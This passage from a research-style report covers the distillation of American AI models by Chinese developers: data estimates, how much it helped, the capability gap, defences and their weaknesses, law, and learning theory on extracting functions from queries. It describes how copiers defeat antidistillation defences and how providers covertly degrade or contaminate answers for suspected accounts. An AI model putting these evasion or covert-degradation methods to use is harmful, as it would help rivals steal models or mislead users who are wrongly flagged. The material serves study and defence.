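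These projects were small. The 10,750 examples from 2024 were about one percent of the number DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its smaller models, and GPT-4o was an old model by 2026. The papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers treated answers from American models as ordinary training data, but they do not show that China's best models depend on those answers.

According to AsiaOne, American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm promises. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not answer Reuters' questions, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on Anthropic's letter.

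### How much text the campaigns collected

Anthropic counted exchanges, but what matters for training is how much useful text they contained. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax together had 16.4 million exchanges, so they would have collected

16.4 million × 10,000 to 25,000 = 164 to 410 billion tokens,

which Lambert rounds to 150 to 400 billion. The same assumption gives an estimate for each of the four companies. The last column divides it by the roughly 4 billion tokens with which DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models.

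| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Multiple of the R1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.4–0.9 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 9–21 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 33–81 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 72–180 |

By this estimate, three of the companies collected far more data than DeepSeek needed to turn ordinary open models into ones that reason well. Lambert compares the total for Moonshot and MiniMax with the roughly 20 billion tokens of worked examples available for Olmo 3, a model he helped build. He thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable for Olmo 3.

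Lambert may be too quick to dismiss DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, because at his upper figure they would contain almost as many tokens as the R1 data. But DeepSeek used some of the exchanges for grading, and a grade can be very short.

The true totals could be much lower than those in the table. When an agent works through a long task, each request typically repeats the instructions, files and earlier steps, so the same text may count dozens of times. The security agencies reported only "billions of tokens" from "millions" of exchanges, across all six Chinese companies and four American model families. That would be closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange. Even at that rate, Alibaba's campaign would have yielded about 29 billion tokens, seven times the R1 data.

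The companies therefore probably had enough text to make a difference to their models. But a large dataset does not guarantee a better student model, and Lambert considers how to use the answers a research problem in itself. The R1 data also consisted largely of reasoning problems, while MiniMax wanted to teach a model to program as an agent, which may take more examples or different ones.

### How much the campaigns helped

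An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert is closer to the second view. He thinks Anthropic has reason to be concerned and that the data could noticeably improve a model, especially in skills for which its developer has no training of its own. But he doubts that distillation is crucial to these companies, because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, and most of the computing power for that goes into generating the model's own attempts.

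Beren Millidge, who works at the American AI company Zyphra, goes further and calls the effect oversold. He thinks distilled answers mostly give a model a good start, and the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. He adds that Western companies get similar data from people by paying experts, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts too, so he expects that losing access to American models would leave Chinese developers with a slower and more expensive source of data but would not stop them.

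Both men have done this kind of work, but both also have a stake in the question, since Zyphra also trains on other companies' models and Lambert's team relied heavily on generated data. Their argument from reinforcement learning also overlooks how much help a rival can get with the tasks and the scoring, even though it has to generate its own model's attempts. According to Anthropic, the companies used Claude to invent tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and to supply answers, and DeepSeek used it to score attempts. Millidge lists varied tasks and reliable scoring among the hardest parts of reinforcement learning.

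Epoch AI guesses, on what it admits is thin evidence, that distillation lets a developer reach a given range of abilities with several times less computing power. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers had made other improvements too, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as the upper bound in that case.

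In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation makes it go *s* times as far, the remaining disadvantage is a factor of

10/*s*

With *s* = 4, the rival is still behind by a factor of 2.5. The leader can also distil its own models, including ones it has not released, so the rival's relative gain may be smaller. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces a tenfold gap but does not close it, except perhaps in a few narrow skills.

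Epoch AI's guess seems the most reasonable of these views. If it is right, distillation is a serious form of leakage, because a saving of that size would be worth a great deal to a company that cannot buy enough chips. A former Alibaba engineer made a similar point to Reuters, saying that a Chinese team can pay for one expensive answer from an American model and reuse it many times. But without good engineers and a large supply of chips, a developer would not have come close to the American models through this saving alone.

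### The gap between American and Chinese models

SCSP compared the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The first three gaps in this table are approximate because SCSP read them off a chart.

| Date | American lead on the index |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 points |
| January 2025, with DeepSeek-R1 | about 3 points |
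| November 2025 | about 9 points |
| Mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 against Kimi K3 | 5 points (163 to 158) |

Other measures also show a fairly small gap. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind. In November CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet but still trailed the leading American ones. In March 2026 the gap on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, was 39 points, according to CryptoRank's *ByteDance's Dola-Seed nearly erases Claude's lead*. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model

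1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 56 percent

of the time. Estimates of six to 12 months were still common before July, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes.

Debate then followed over whether Kimi K3 had closed the gap between Chinese and American models. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. But Moonshot itself placed K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*.

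The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess, and suspected that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical work. Lambert had made the same complaint about Chinese models in general. The British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind on cyberattack tasks. American companies have released stronger models since the summer, and all these comparisons exclude unreleased models.

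A lag of about six months is far shorter than the years that separated the Tu-4 from the B-29 or the Ryads from IBM's computers. But AI improves much faster than bombers did, and Mowshowitz points out that six months of progress now amounts to more than it used to.

### Why the gap cannot show the cause

The timing in the index fits badly with the claim that distillation is the main reason Chinese models caught up. The gap narrowed mostly between September 2023 and January 2025, while the security agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. It then widened during 2025, when the campaigns were under way. Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have widened more without distillation.

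A single gap between two countries can't show how much distillation contributed, because too many other things changed in the same years. OpenAI showed with o1 that long reasoning worked, and rivals soon found ways to achieve it. Chinese companies published new methods and read each other's papers, and American export limits changed which chips they could buy. SCSP, which treats distillation as a serious threat in its report, also acknowledges that these influences can't be separated this way.

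ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a possible comparison. According to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly began restricting the use of rival models' output in 2023 because he thought the company should develop its own abilities even if it fell behind for a while. Neither Anthropic nor the security agencies named ByteDance. Stan (2026) points out in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that several smaller companies that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance.

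This is weaker evidence that distillation helps than it seems. The Chinese model that came within 39 points of Claude on Arena in March 2026 was ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, so a company that avoided distillation had the top Chinese model on that measure only a few months earlier. It is also unclear how strict the policy was. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) describes remarks to one research team and notes that the underlying report did not mention a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

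Researchers can also look for traces of a teacher model in a student model's writing. One method compares the words and phrases that different models overuse, and its results suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's output to Gemini's. But the internet contains a lot of AI-written text, so a model can pick up another model's habits without its developer ever querying that model. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Shared phrases can at most show that a company used a teacher's text, not how much the company gained from it.

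K3's uneven results may be a better clue. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks. Moonshot may have asked American models little about the subject, but it might also have put little effort of its own into that skill, which would produce the same weakness.

Someone with Anthropic's records could test this more carefully, using the method that economists applied to China's railway patents. They would measure how much the accused companies' models improved in the skills that the campaigns targeted, subtract their improvement in other skills, and then subtract the same difference for ByteDance's models. A large remainder would be evidence of distillation. It would also be evidence if the accused companies suddenly lost access and their progress in the targeted skills then slowed, while ByteDance's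 did not.

The clearest evidence would come from training two copies of the same base model with the same computing power, but including the American models' answers in the training data for only one. Developers routinely check what a new batch of data adds before they use it in a large model, so the accused companies may well have run such tests, but they have little reason to publish the results.

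## Defences against distillation and how well they work

Unlike the maker of an exported weapon, an AI company can still choose who gets its model's answers and what those answers contain. If these controls fail, it can turn to the courts or the government.

### Keeping distillers out

If a company could recognise distillers, it could block them with almost no effect on honest customers, but a single request rarely identifies a distiller. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, and it looks suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send variations of it.

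Anthropic has built software to detect such patterns and tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had abused most often. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large business would.

Distillers can replace lost accounts quickly. Anthropic bans sales to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, but when it closes a reseller's account, the reseller opens another. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, infer from public reports that providers mostly recognise distillation campaigns in hindsight. They still think looking for patterns across many requests could work better than altering individual answers, if providers learn to spot campaigns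 in time to stop them.

A provider can also have its model refuse questions on a whole subject. Safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, which reportedly kept a rival from distilling its skills in that field. Honest security specialists lose those answers too, so this defence is practical only for a few dangerous subjects.

Distillers who spread their requests over several providers would be easier to catch if the providers shared information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law lets competitors tell each other. The article argues that narrow sharing would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will limit it until the government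 confirms this. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed bill that would settle the legal question.

### Hiding the reasoning

A model's reasoning trace is excellent training material, but many customers want only the answer, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show only a summary of the reasoning. Many providers have also stopped or restricted the sale of token probabilities, from which a student model learns more than it does from text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes another measure, revealed when Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026. Anthropic's API had been silently adding descriptions of made-up tools to some sessions, presumably to contaminate any training data rivals collected from them.

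Summaries of a model's reasoning protect against distillation less than they seem to. Even without reinforcement learning, the small student that Allouah and colleagues trained on summaries became much better at grade-school mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, as a serious rival would. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the student. They had also recovered the hidden reasoning traces of Claude and GPT, with the companies' knowledge. For these two teachers, students trained on the summaries ended up about as good as students trained on the hidden traces.

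A summary still names the main steps of a solution, which may be enough for a model trained on summaries to get some early successes in reinforcement learning and improve from there. The models tested were small and worked on mathematics, so the result may not hold for a large model learning to carry out long tasks as an agent. Summaries also prevent honest customers from checking the model's full working.

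### An answer that helps a customer also helps a student

Distillation copies how a model answers questions, which is also what customers pay for. A provider that makes its answers less useful for training student models therefore risks making them worse for customers too.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured both effects. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters answered 10,000 questions, and Jiang altered the answers in nine different ways before training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on them. This table shows the strongest version of each defence:

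| Defence | Student's maths | Student's programming | Teacher's own maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Most of the defences did more harm to customers than to the student. Deliberately wrong answers lowered the teacher's mathematics score by 18 points and the student's by only one. Rewording also broke some of the teacher's programs. Only removing the reasoning made the student much worse, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that programming was not seriously affected because a program contains its own reasoning.

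The teacher's drop to 12.6 percent is odd, though. A company that hides its model's reasoning withholds the steps after the model has finished working, so correct answers should stay correct. Jiang's procedure apparently spoiled many of the answers, which would also have made them worse training material. The experiment therefore probably overstates both how well hiding reasoning protects a model and how much it reduces the model's accuracy. The student was also already a capable model. If little of its score came from training on the teacher's answers, spoiling them could not lower that score much.

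### Antidistillation sampling

A cleverer defence would change only the parts of an answer that matter more to a student than to a customer. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, try to do this one token at a time:

1. The provider chooses a small open model to stand in for the rival's student, because it doesn't know which model the rival will train. It measures how badly this stand-in does on a set of reasoning problems, and calculates the direction *g* in which a change to its weights *w* would make it worse fastest.
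2. The provider copies the stand-in and moves the copy's weights a tiny distance *ε* in that direction, so that the copy is slightly worse at reasoning.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the stand-in and its worse copy both compute a probability for every possible token. Each token gets a score:

   Δ = [log *p*(token; *w* + *εg*) − log *p*(token; *w*)] / *ε*

The score, Δ, is positive if the worse copy gives the token a higher probability. Training on that token should push a student towards being worse. The teacher multiplies its own probability for each token by exp(*λ*Δ), rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and samples a token from them. A larger *λ* gives more protection but makes the teacher's answers worse.

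Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and their values of *λ*Δ are −1, 0.5 and 1. The new probabilities are 22, 50 and 28 percent. The token that was most likely is now the least likely, because it would have taught the student most.

In the original test, the defence left the student worse than before distillation while the teacher still solved 70 percent of grade-school problems. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's score had dropped to 20 percent. But even 70 percent is a large drop, since Allouah and colleagues measured 87 percent for the same teacher without the defence.

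A variation in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of a trace, so that the change is harder to notice. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten traces cut a student's score on a broad exam to about 10 percent, no better than guessing. However, Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can make traces much harder to read. In a related point about all such tests, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) notes that a teacher can keep its accuracy and still produce reasoning too unnatural to be useful to a customer.

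### What happens when the copier tries harder

In the early tests, the copier asked each question once and trained on every answer it received. Three groups have since tested antidistillation sampling against copiers that put in slightly more effort.

Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the answers that helped it most. At a setting that lowered the teacher's score by five points, an ordinary student scored 34 percent on grade-school problems, compared with about 57 percent after learning from an undefended teacher. The more selective student scored 52 percent, so most of the protection was lost. The defence also made the teacher take 2.9 times as long to answer. Allouah and colleagues propose a faster defence, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model and takes 1.6 times as long. The selective student scored 49 percent against it.

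Libon and colleagues argue that a defence has no single score, because the result depends on how many requests the copier can make, how many different questions it has, and which features the API offers. Tidying up the collected text was enough to make distillation worthwhile again at every setting that left the teacher with at least 70 percent. At the milder settings, a copier recovered almost everything if it could make twice as many requests as it had questions, or if the API let it write the beginning of the model's answer, a feature that newer Claude models no longer offer.

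A provider would find it hard to prevent the copier's extra requests, because honest customers also have to ask again when a defence makes answers less reliable. Libon and colleagues found that allowing the copier as many retries as a customer would need was enough to undo most of the damage at the defence's stronger settings.

Javaheri and colleagues gave the student reinforcement learning after distillation. Their defence reduced the teacher's performance by 10 or 30 percent, which they consider more than a real provider could accept. Students trained on the defended teacher's traces did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning they performed almost as well as a student of the undefended teacher. They also did better than a model that had received only reinforcement learning, so the spoiled traces still helped. The harm lasted only when the defence reduced the teacher's performance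 by 86 percent.

All three tests used small models and mathematics problems. A real rival has larger models, more money and better engineers, so it would probably overcome these defences more easily. Javaheri and colleagues add that competition limits how much a provider can degrade its answers, because customers would switch to a better model with weaker protection. A monopolist could degrade its answers further because its customers would have no alternative.

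### Spoiling only the suspects' answers

A provider can alter responses only for accounts it suspects of distillation, as the three security agencies advise, leaving most customers unaffected. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026), published in November, describes a method for doing this. When a detector flags a request, the provider adjusts the model's internal calculations so that it reasons in one of four unhelpful styles. For example, the model may work on an irrelevant problem or start with a wrong approach before correcting itself. The final answer is usually still correct, and the method needs no second model and adds little delay.

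Ngo and Chattopadhyay prefer this to closing the account because a distiller who loses an account opens another, but one who doesn't notice the altered answers keeps paying for poor data. However, students' mathematics scores fell by only about 6 to 12 percent, and the strongest student lost least. The detector also has to catch most of the distiller's requests, because when only half of the training answers were altered, the students did about as well as with none altered.

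A rival could also have another model rewrite the answers in a plain style. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried this with a 14-billion-parameter model, the damage largely disappeared, and some styles became easier to learn from than the original answers. The security agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

Customers whom the detector flags by mistake would receive deliberately confusing reasoning without knowing why. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not measure how much this would harm them.

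### Marking text to prove copying

Watermarking may help to prove distillation later, but it doesn't prevent it. In a common scheme, a secret rule favours half of the vocabulary at each step, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. In 1,000 words of ordinary text, about 500 would be favoured, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a text with 560 would be strong evidence of the watermark. If a student model learns this preference from its teacher's outputs, its own text may carry the watermark too.

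Watermarks largely avoid the conflict between serving customers and hindering student models because they don't rely on making the answers worse. But Javaheri and colleagues warn that a watermark's subtle patterns often disappear when someone rewords the text. Even if the watermark survived, the rival would still have its model. The provider would only have evidence, and how useful that is depends on the law.

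### Whether distillation breaks the law

Breaking a provider's terms of service lets the provider close the account, but it doesn't make distillation theft. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, goes through the American laws that might apply and finds that most fit badly:

- **Copyright** protects human authors, and an AI model is not one. Distillation also does not copy the model's code.
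- **Patents** don't cover it either, because training on answers does not by itself use a patented method.
- **Trade secret law** requires the owner to keep the information secret, while anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. The claim would be stronger against a rival that obtained reasoning the provider deliberately hides.
- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act**, the main federal law against hacking, is the most promising. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people do not break it merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. But distillers who return under false identities after a provider has cut them off might.

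Sokhansanj concludes that the government should pursue the fraudulent accounts but not the use of the answers. Others want sanctions because an American judgment would have limited effect on a company in China.

According to Just Security, the White House memorandum of April 2026 promised that the administration would share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop good practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. These commitments were milder than the crackdown described in AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).

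The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign distillers and the resellers who help them, and would create a public list of offenders. Officials would then decide whether to restrict American exports to them. The president could also freeze their assets but would not have to, which leaves room to bargain. Congress had apparently still not passed the bill in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* on a separate bipartisan bill that would have the standards agency NIST write guidance for companies.

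The IAPS policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) calls on the government to go further, with specific penalties and measures that address distillers' access to advanced chips.

### Would broad rules hurt the wrong people?

Nathan Lambert fears that such measures would do more harm in the United States than in China. In *The distillation panic*, published by Interconnects, he points out that academics and small companies routinely train on other models' answers. His own team's Olmo models learned from both open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese ones. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Providers have rarely enforced their terms against this practice.

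Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep distilling regardless of American law, while American researchers would avoid anything legally doubtful. He worries most that Congress might effectively ban Chinese open models because their developers distilled American ones. Many American researchers depend on those models, and he thinks replacing them would take at least six months.

Supporters reply that the measures target foreign companies that use fraudulent accounts, and the White House memorandum calls legitimate distillation vital to open models. This answers much of the objection to access rules but is less convincing for sanctions. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that freezing a Chinese developer's assets would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its open models. It recommends that the government issue licences and allow transition periods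 to limit the disruption.

Lambert also cites an argument from the investor Kevin Xu that American companies may be better off if their rivals keep distilling. Developers who depend on a leader's answers may never learn the techniques they would need to overtake it, and cutting them off would force them to learn those techniques.

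## What theory says about learning a function from its answers

Computer scientists have studied a more general form of the distiller's problem since the 1980s. A learner sends inputs to a function that it cannot look inside, receives the outputs, and tries to predict the outputs for inputs it hasn't tried. The function could be a language model, a price calculator, a lock or a cipher. Depending on the function, the learner may need only a few queries, or may still be unable to predict new outputs after billions.

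### Functions that a few answers give away

Suppose a delivery company's website calculates prices from a secret base charge, a secret rate per kilogram and a secret rate per kilometre. A competitor asks for three quotes. A parcel of 0 kg going 0 km costs €5, 1 kg going 0 km costs €7, and 0 kg going 1 km costs €5.50. The base charge must be €5 and the rates €2 per kilogram and €0.50 per kilometre, so the competitor can work out every other price.

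The same method works for any linear function of *n* inputs:

*f*(*x*) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A linear function with *n* inputs multiplies each input by its own weight *w*, adds the results, and then adds a constant *b*. Setting every input to 0 gives *b*. Setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0 gives that input's *w* plus *b*, and subtracting *b* leaves *w*. Recovering the whole function this way takes *n* + 1 questions.

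The questions have to be well chosen, though. If the competitor had asked about 1 kg going 1 km, 2 kg going 2 km and 3 kg going 3 km, the quotes would have been €7.50, €10 and €12.50. It would have learned that the two rates add up to €2.50 but not what each one is, and more questions with equal numbers of kilograms and kilometres would not have helped.

A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time, moves between a fixed number of internal states, and outputs yes or no at the end. Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) showed how to learn any such machine efficiently. Suppose the machine outputs yes for strings with an even number of 1s. The string "1" gets a no and "11" gets a yes, so the learner knows they lead to different states. But "11" and the empty string get the same output whatever symbols the learner adds to the end of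 both, so it treats them as leading to the same state.

Once the learner has sorted the beginnings this way, it guesses the whole machine. If the guess is wrong, a teacher supplies a string on which the guess fails, and the learner can use that string to find at least one state it had missed. The learner therefore makes at most *n* − 1 wrong guesses about a machine with *n* states.

The corrections are essential. A lock that opens for only one 40-digit binary code is an automaton with just 42 states, but without a teacher, a learner might have to try about a trillion codes to find it. If there is a teacher, the learner can guess that the lock never opens, and the teacher will correct it by giving the code.

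An API answers a rival's questions but doesn't show where the rival's copy is wrong. The rival can partly make up for this by testing the copy on new questions and comparing its answers with the original's. This will find mistakes that affect common questions, but it will almost certainly miss behavior that only one input among very many triggers, such as a lock that opens for a single code.

### How many examples are enough

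Learning theory has a standard bound for learners that receive random examples instead of choosing their questions. Let *H* be the set of functions that the hidden function might be, and |*H*| the number of functions in it. The learner picks any function in *H* that fits all *m* of its examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its choice will be wrong on at most a share *ε* of new questions from the same source, as long as

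*m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*))

The proof starts with a function that is wrong on more than a share *ε* of the questions. Such a function fits one random example with probability below 1 − *ε*, and all *m* examples with probability below (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, which is at most *e*^(−*εm*). There are at most |*H*| such functions, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is below |*H*|*e*^(−*εm*). Requiring this to be at most *δ* and solving for *m* gives the bound.

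If the hidden function depends on 20 yes-or-no settings, for example, *H* has 2²⁰ members, about a million, and ln|*H*| is 13.9. A learner that wants to be 99 percent sure of making at most 1 percent errors needs no more than

100 × (13.9 + 4.6) ≈ 1,850 examples.

Adding another setting doubles the number of possible functions but adds only 69 examples.

The bound is nearly useless for a large AI model. At 16 bits per weight, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, trained on R1's answers, has 2 to the power of 512 billion possible settings. The bound then gives a figure of about 35 trillion examples. DeepSeek used 800,000, and the student came fairly close to R1 in mathematics.

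This is consistent with the bound, which gives a number of examples that is always enough, though fewer may work. The bound has to allow for every possible setting of the weights, including the vast majority that produce gibberish. DeepSeek's student started from an open model that could already write and calculate, so training only had to find a fairly modest change. Huge numbers of settings also compute almost the same function, and the student needed only one.

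The bound covers only new questions from the same source as the examples, so a distilled model that perfectly fits a teacher's answers about mathematics is not guaranteed to match the teacher's answers about law.

The bound also leaves out the computation needed to find a function that fits. A computer can try all million functions in the example with 20 settings, but nobody can try every combination of values for 32 billion weights. Developers instead find good weights through many small adjustments, which works well for language models. For some other functions, there is strong evidence that no efficient search exists.

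### Functions whose answers don't help

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced pseudorandom functions in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986). The function's owner picks a secret key *k*, such as a random 128-bit string. Anyone who has the key can quickly compute the output *F*ₖ(*x*) for any input *x*. An observer without the key may ask for the output on any input, and may choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. The function is pseudorandom if no efficient observer can distinguish it from a function whose outputs were all chosen by coin flips.

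An efficient observer therefore can't predict the output for an input it hasn't asked about. Past coin flips give no information about the next one, so an observer that could predict *F*ₖ could distinguish it from coin flips.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built their functions from a generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that still looks random. To compute the output for the input 101, the owner:

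1. applies the generator to the key and keeps the right half of the result, because the first digit is 1;
2. applies the generator to that half and keeps the left half, because the second digit is 0;
3. applies it once more and keeps the right half, which is the output.

An input of 128 digits takes only 128 steps, although there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

In principle, two 128-bit outputs are nearly always enough to identify a 128-bit key, because hardly any other key would produce both. But a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The number of possible functions is small enough that the sample bound is only about 9,300 examples, far fewer than for a language model. But it is still too large to search, so nobody could learn the function from those examples.

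In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to show that some ordinary-looking kinds of function are hard to learn. Their argument starts from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. A rival can make as many examples of decryption as it likes by encrypting messages of its own. If such examples were enough to learn how to decrypt, anyone could break the system.

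Kearns and Valiant then showed that logical formulas, finite automata and a simple type of neural network can all perform the essential step of decryption, if the input arrives in a suitable form. An efficient method for learning all functions of these kinds from random examples would therefore also break encryption systems such as RSA. Angluin's method, however, learns finite automata easily by using chosen questions and corrections.

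Even a linear function becomes hard to learn after a small change. Suppose the owner keeps only the remainder after dividing each answer by some number *q*, and adds a small random error. Finding the *w*'s from random inputs is then the problem of "learning with errors", which cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. A learner that could choose its inputs could still find them easily by asking about the same input many times and averaging out the errors.

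Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, replaced the random errors with a fixed rounding rule and proved that fairly small neural networks with two hidden layers can compute the result. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard for quantum computers, then no efficient method can learn these networks from random examples. The number of examples enough to identify the secret grows only in proportion to its length, so the learner is again limited by computing power rather than by a lack of information.

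Networks of a similar type can be easy to copy when the copier chooses the questions. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov extracted a network with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using about three million queries. Each unit in such a network is either on or off, and between the switching points the whole network is linear. The researchers moved the input along a line, found the points where the output changed slope, and worked out the weights from those changes. They needed very precise numerical outputs, and they attacked ordinary networks rather than ones built to be hard to learn.

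That last difference limits what the hardness results show. Even if no method can learn *every* network of some kind, a method might still learn nearly all the networks people actually train.

### Code that runs but cannot be understood

A rival that steals or buys a program has its code as well as its answers, but the owner might be able to make the code impossible to understand, which computer scientists call obfuscation. Encrypted software in a weapon becomes readable when the weapon decrypts it to run, whereas well-obfuscated software would stay unreadable while it ran.

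Boaz Barak and six co-authors defined ideal obfuscation in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001). Under their definition, a rival with the obfuscated code can compute no more than it could with query access alone. The paper proves that no method can achieve this for all programs.

Their counterexample, in slightly simplified form, is a program containing two secret random numbers, *α* and *β*, and a secret message. It has two modes:

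- **In mode 1** the user enters a number. The program returns *β* if the number is *α*, and 0 otherwise.
- **In mode 2** the user enters another program. The first program runs it on *α* and returns the secret message if the result is *β*. Otherwise it returns 0.

A rival with only query access will almost certainly see nothing but zeros. If *α* has 128 bits, a billion billion guesses would have about a 3 in 10²¹ chance of finding it. Mode 2 doesn't help, because the rival would have to write a program that turns *α* into *β* without knowing either number.

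A rival with the code already has such a program, because the code in mode 1 turns *α* into *β*. The rival runs the code in mode 2 with the code itself as the input and receives the secret message. This works however thoroughly the owner has scrambled the code, because the rival never has to read it.

The counterexample is rather artificial, because few real programs take other programs as input and test them in this way. It rules out a method that protects every program, but owners can still protect particular ones. For instance, a program that checks a password can store a scrambled version that is practically impossible to unscramble, then scramble whatever the user types and compare the two.

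Barak and his co-authors also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Suppose two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input. One might calculate (*x* + 1)², for example, and the other *x*² + 2*x* + 1. Nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of the two was obfuscated. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first serious candidate in 2013. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction whose security rests on well-studied assumptions, though it was far too slow for practical use.

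Indistinguishability obfuscation is guaranteed to hide only which of several equivalent programs the owner used, so it can't protect something that all of them reveal. A rival could still extract the message from Barak's program if it were obfuscated this way.

Obfuscation also doesn't stop anyone from running the program. A rival that stole an obfuscated AI model could run it without limit on its own computers, and could distil it without needing an account that the owner could close. But obfuscation might prevent retraining. A rival with a model's unobfuscated weights can adjust them by training the model further, even though people understand little of what the weights do. If the rival couldn't make sense of the code at all, it would have no weights to adjust.

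### Extracting parameters from commercial models

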